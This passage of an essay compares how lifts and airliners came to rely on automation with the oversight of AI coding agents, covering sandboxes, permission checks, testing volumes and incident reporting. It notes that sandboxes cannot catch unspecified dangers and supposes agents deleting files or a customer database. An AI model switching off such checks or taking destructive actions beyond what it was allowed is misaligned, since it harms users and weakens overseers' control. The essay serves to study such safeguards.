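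Engineers automated the rest of the operator's job gradually. Automatic levelling arrived in the early 1920s. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes patents that the manufacturer Otis applied for in 1925. In one system, the car stopped automatically wherever passengers had pressed a button, but an operator still worked the doors and started the car. Another system used much the same machinery without an operator. Gray attributes the first design to the inventors' reluctance to remove the operator completely, particularly from large buildings with fast lifts.

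The operator also kept the doors from closing on passengers. Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* traces how machines took over this task, starting with light beams across the doorway in the 1930s. In 1952 Otis introduced a sensor that reversed the doors if a passenger's body came within four inches.

Building owners had a financial reason to want driverless lifts. Gray quotes an Otis estimate from 1927 that running two lifts around the clock took four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year. Passengers were less keen. In a radio interview with WFDD, Gray says that people walked into early driverless lifts, looked around and walked straight out to ask where the operator was.

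Even some experts, such as Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought lifts without operators were impractical for busy offices. As Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* recounts, he patented a system in which operators at a console would watch several lifts on television and dispatch each car. This would have made the lift operator a supervisor of several machines, but automatic lifts mostly spread without such a person. In New York, the number of operators fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to their union president, quoted in a news report on Realtime1960s.

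The case shows fairly clearly that machines can do an operator's safety work, but there is less evidence on how much safer lifts became once the operators had left. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* notes that no national agency collected accident figures in that period, so even the safety of lifts with operators is uncertain. The engineer Charles Lerch called automatic lifts "substantially safer" in a 1953 patent application, but he was trying to patent an accessory for them. Interlocks can also fail. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a death in Houston after faulty wiring bypassed one and let a lift travel at full speed with its doors open.

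The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's tools can reach. Anthropic describes its own as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured. Working with all of Claude Code's permission checks switched off is much like leaving the lift's emergency switch on. A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but someone has to specify the danger in advance, so it can stop an agent from deleting files outside a folder but not from forgetting to subtract a refund.

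### Airline safety

Flying became much safer while cockpit automation was growing. *Airline safety*, a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that MIT News summarises, estimates a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a commercial flight, worldwide:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
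| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year. The fatal accident rate shows a similar trend. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

This can be true even if automation has made pilots worse at some tasks. Suppose $e$ is the number of emergencies per million flights, and $m$ is the share that the crew fails to handle. The accident rate is then

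$$a = e \times m$$

If better equipment cuts emergencies from ten per million flights to one, and loss of practice doubles the share of emergencies that the crew fails to handle from 5% to 10%, accidents still fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per million flights. So Bainbridge could be right about the operator's skill even if automation hasn't made flying more dangerous overall.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement automation caused. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares four generations of jets, from early ones with dials and simple autopilots to the latest with computer-controlled flight. Their fatal accident rates per million flights are 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the aircraft, because the first two figures are from around 1981 and 2008, while the last two are from 2025. Airbus also has a commercial interest,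 since its aircraft made 79% of the flights by the latest generation.

The figures for the kinds of accident that new equipment was designed to prevent are more convincing. The third generation of aircraft introduced navigation displays and terrain warnings, and its rate of fatal crashes into terrain by aircraft still under control was 87% below the second's. The fourth generation added software that stops pilots from flying outside safe limits, and its rate of fatal losses of control in flight was 91% below the third's. But a terrain warning only alerts pilots to the danger and leaves them to respond, so part of the gain came from informing pilots rather than replacing them.

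Software can cause accidents as well. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, so its two crashes count against the older design.

Airbus also credits regulation, training, cockpit teamwork and a better safety culture. Differences between countries suggest these factors matter. In 2018–2022, passengers in the group of countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the group with the best. Airlines around the world can buy the same aircraft, so cockpit automation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though some countries have older fleets and worse runways. IATA reports 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on its safety audit's register, and 2.55 for the rest. Safer airlines may be more likely to join, so the audit may not have caused all of that difference.

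### Which conditions do AI agents meet?

Lifts and airliners had several advantages that made it safer to rely on automation. AI agents have only some of them:

| Condition | Lifts | Airliners | General coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One shaft, fixed floors | Flights between airports, in varying weather | Rarely, unless the employer restricts the agent |
| Known failures | Mostly doors and moving cars | Recognised types of accident | Some, such as deleting data |
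| Long testing | Decades | Decades in service | Models may change within months |
| Investigation | Coroners and inspectors, with patchy records | A duty under international law | Detailed logs, but mostly voluntary publication |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail, because developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. This is true of a general agent but less so of a restricted one. An agent that only updates software packages in a sandbox has a fairly narrow task and a manageable list of likely failures. Each restriction makes the agent less flexible, though, and employers usually want agents for their flexibility.

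Interlocks had been used on lifts for about half a century by the time operatorless lifts spread in the 1950s. An industry timeline in the Las Vegas Review-Journal dates interlocks to the 1920s, but Oakes and Dickinson had already found many in Philadelphia that had worked well for 15 years or more. ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* adds that engineers ran many joint tests for the early editions of the US lift safety code, which first appeared in 1921.

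Agents might not need fifty years, because developers can test many copies at once. If an agent ruins a share $p$ of its tasks, the chance that it completes $n$ independent tasks without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This drops below 5% when

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To be 95% confident that an agent ruins fewer than one task in 100,000, a tester would need to see it complete about 300,000 tasks in a row without a failure. That is feasible for short tasks, but Mitchell and colleagues note that testing many-step behaviour costs substantially more than testing single answers. The tasks also have to resemble real work, and the tester has to recognise every failure. If the developer replaces the model, much of the testing has to start again.

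The volume of work done by AI agents is growing much faster than air traffic has in recent decades. Between 2005 and 2025, annual flights by large commercial jets rose from about 23 million to 35 million, and the accident rate fell quickly enough that the number of fatal accidents fell too. If a company's agents take ten times as many actions and the share of harmful ones only halves, five times as many harmful actions will get past supervision that catches the same share of them as before.

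Aviation also learns from its failures, although less reliably than its reputation suggests. IATA found that only 63% of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 had produced a report in line with countries' obligations. The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19% in Africa. AI agents can leave a more complete record than many accident investigators get, because every command and its output can be logged. But no international convention requires anyone to publish the cause when an agent deletes a customer database. A silent defect may also never be investigated, because people may not notice it as they would a plane crash.
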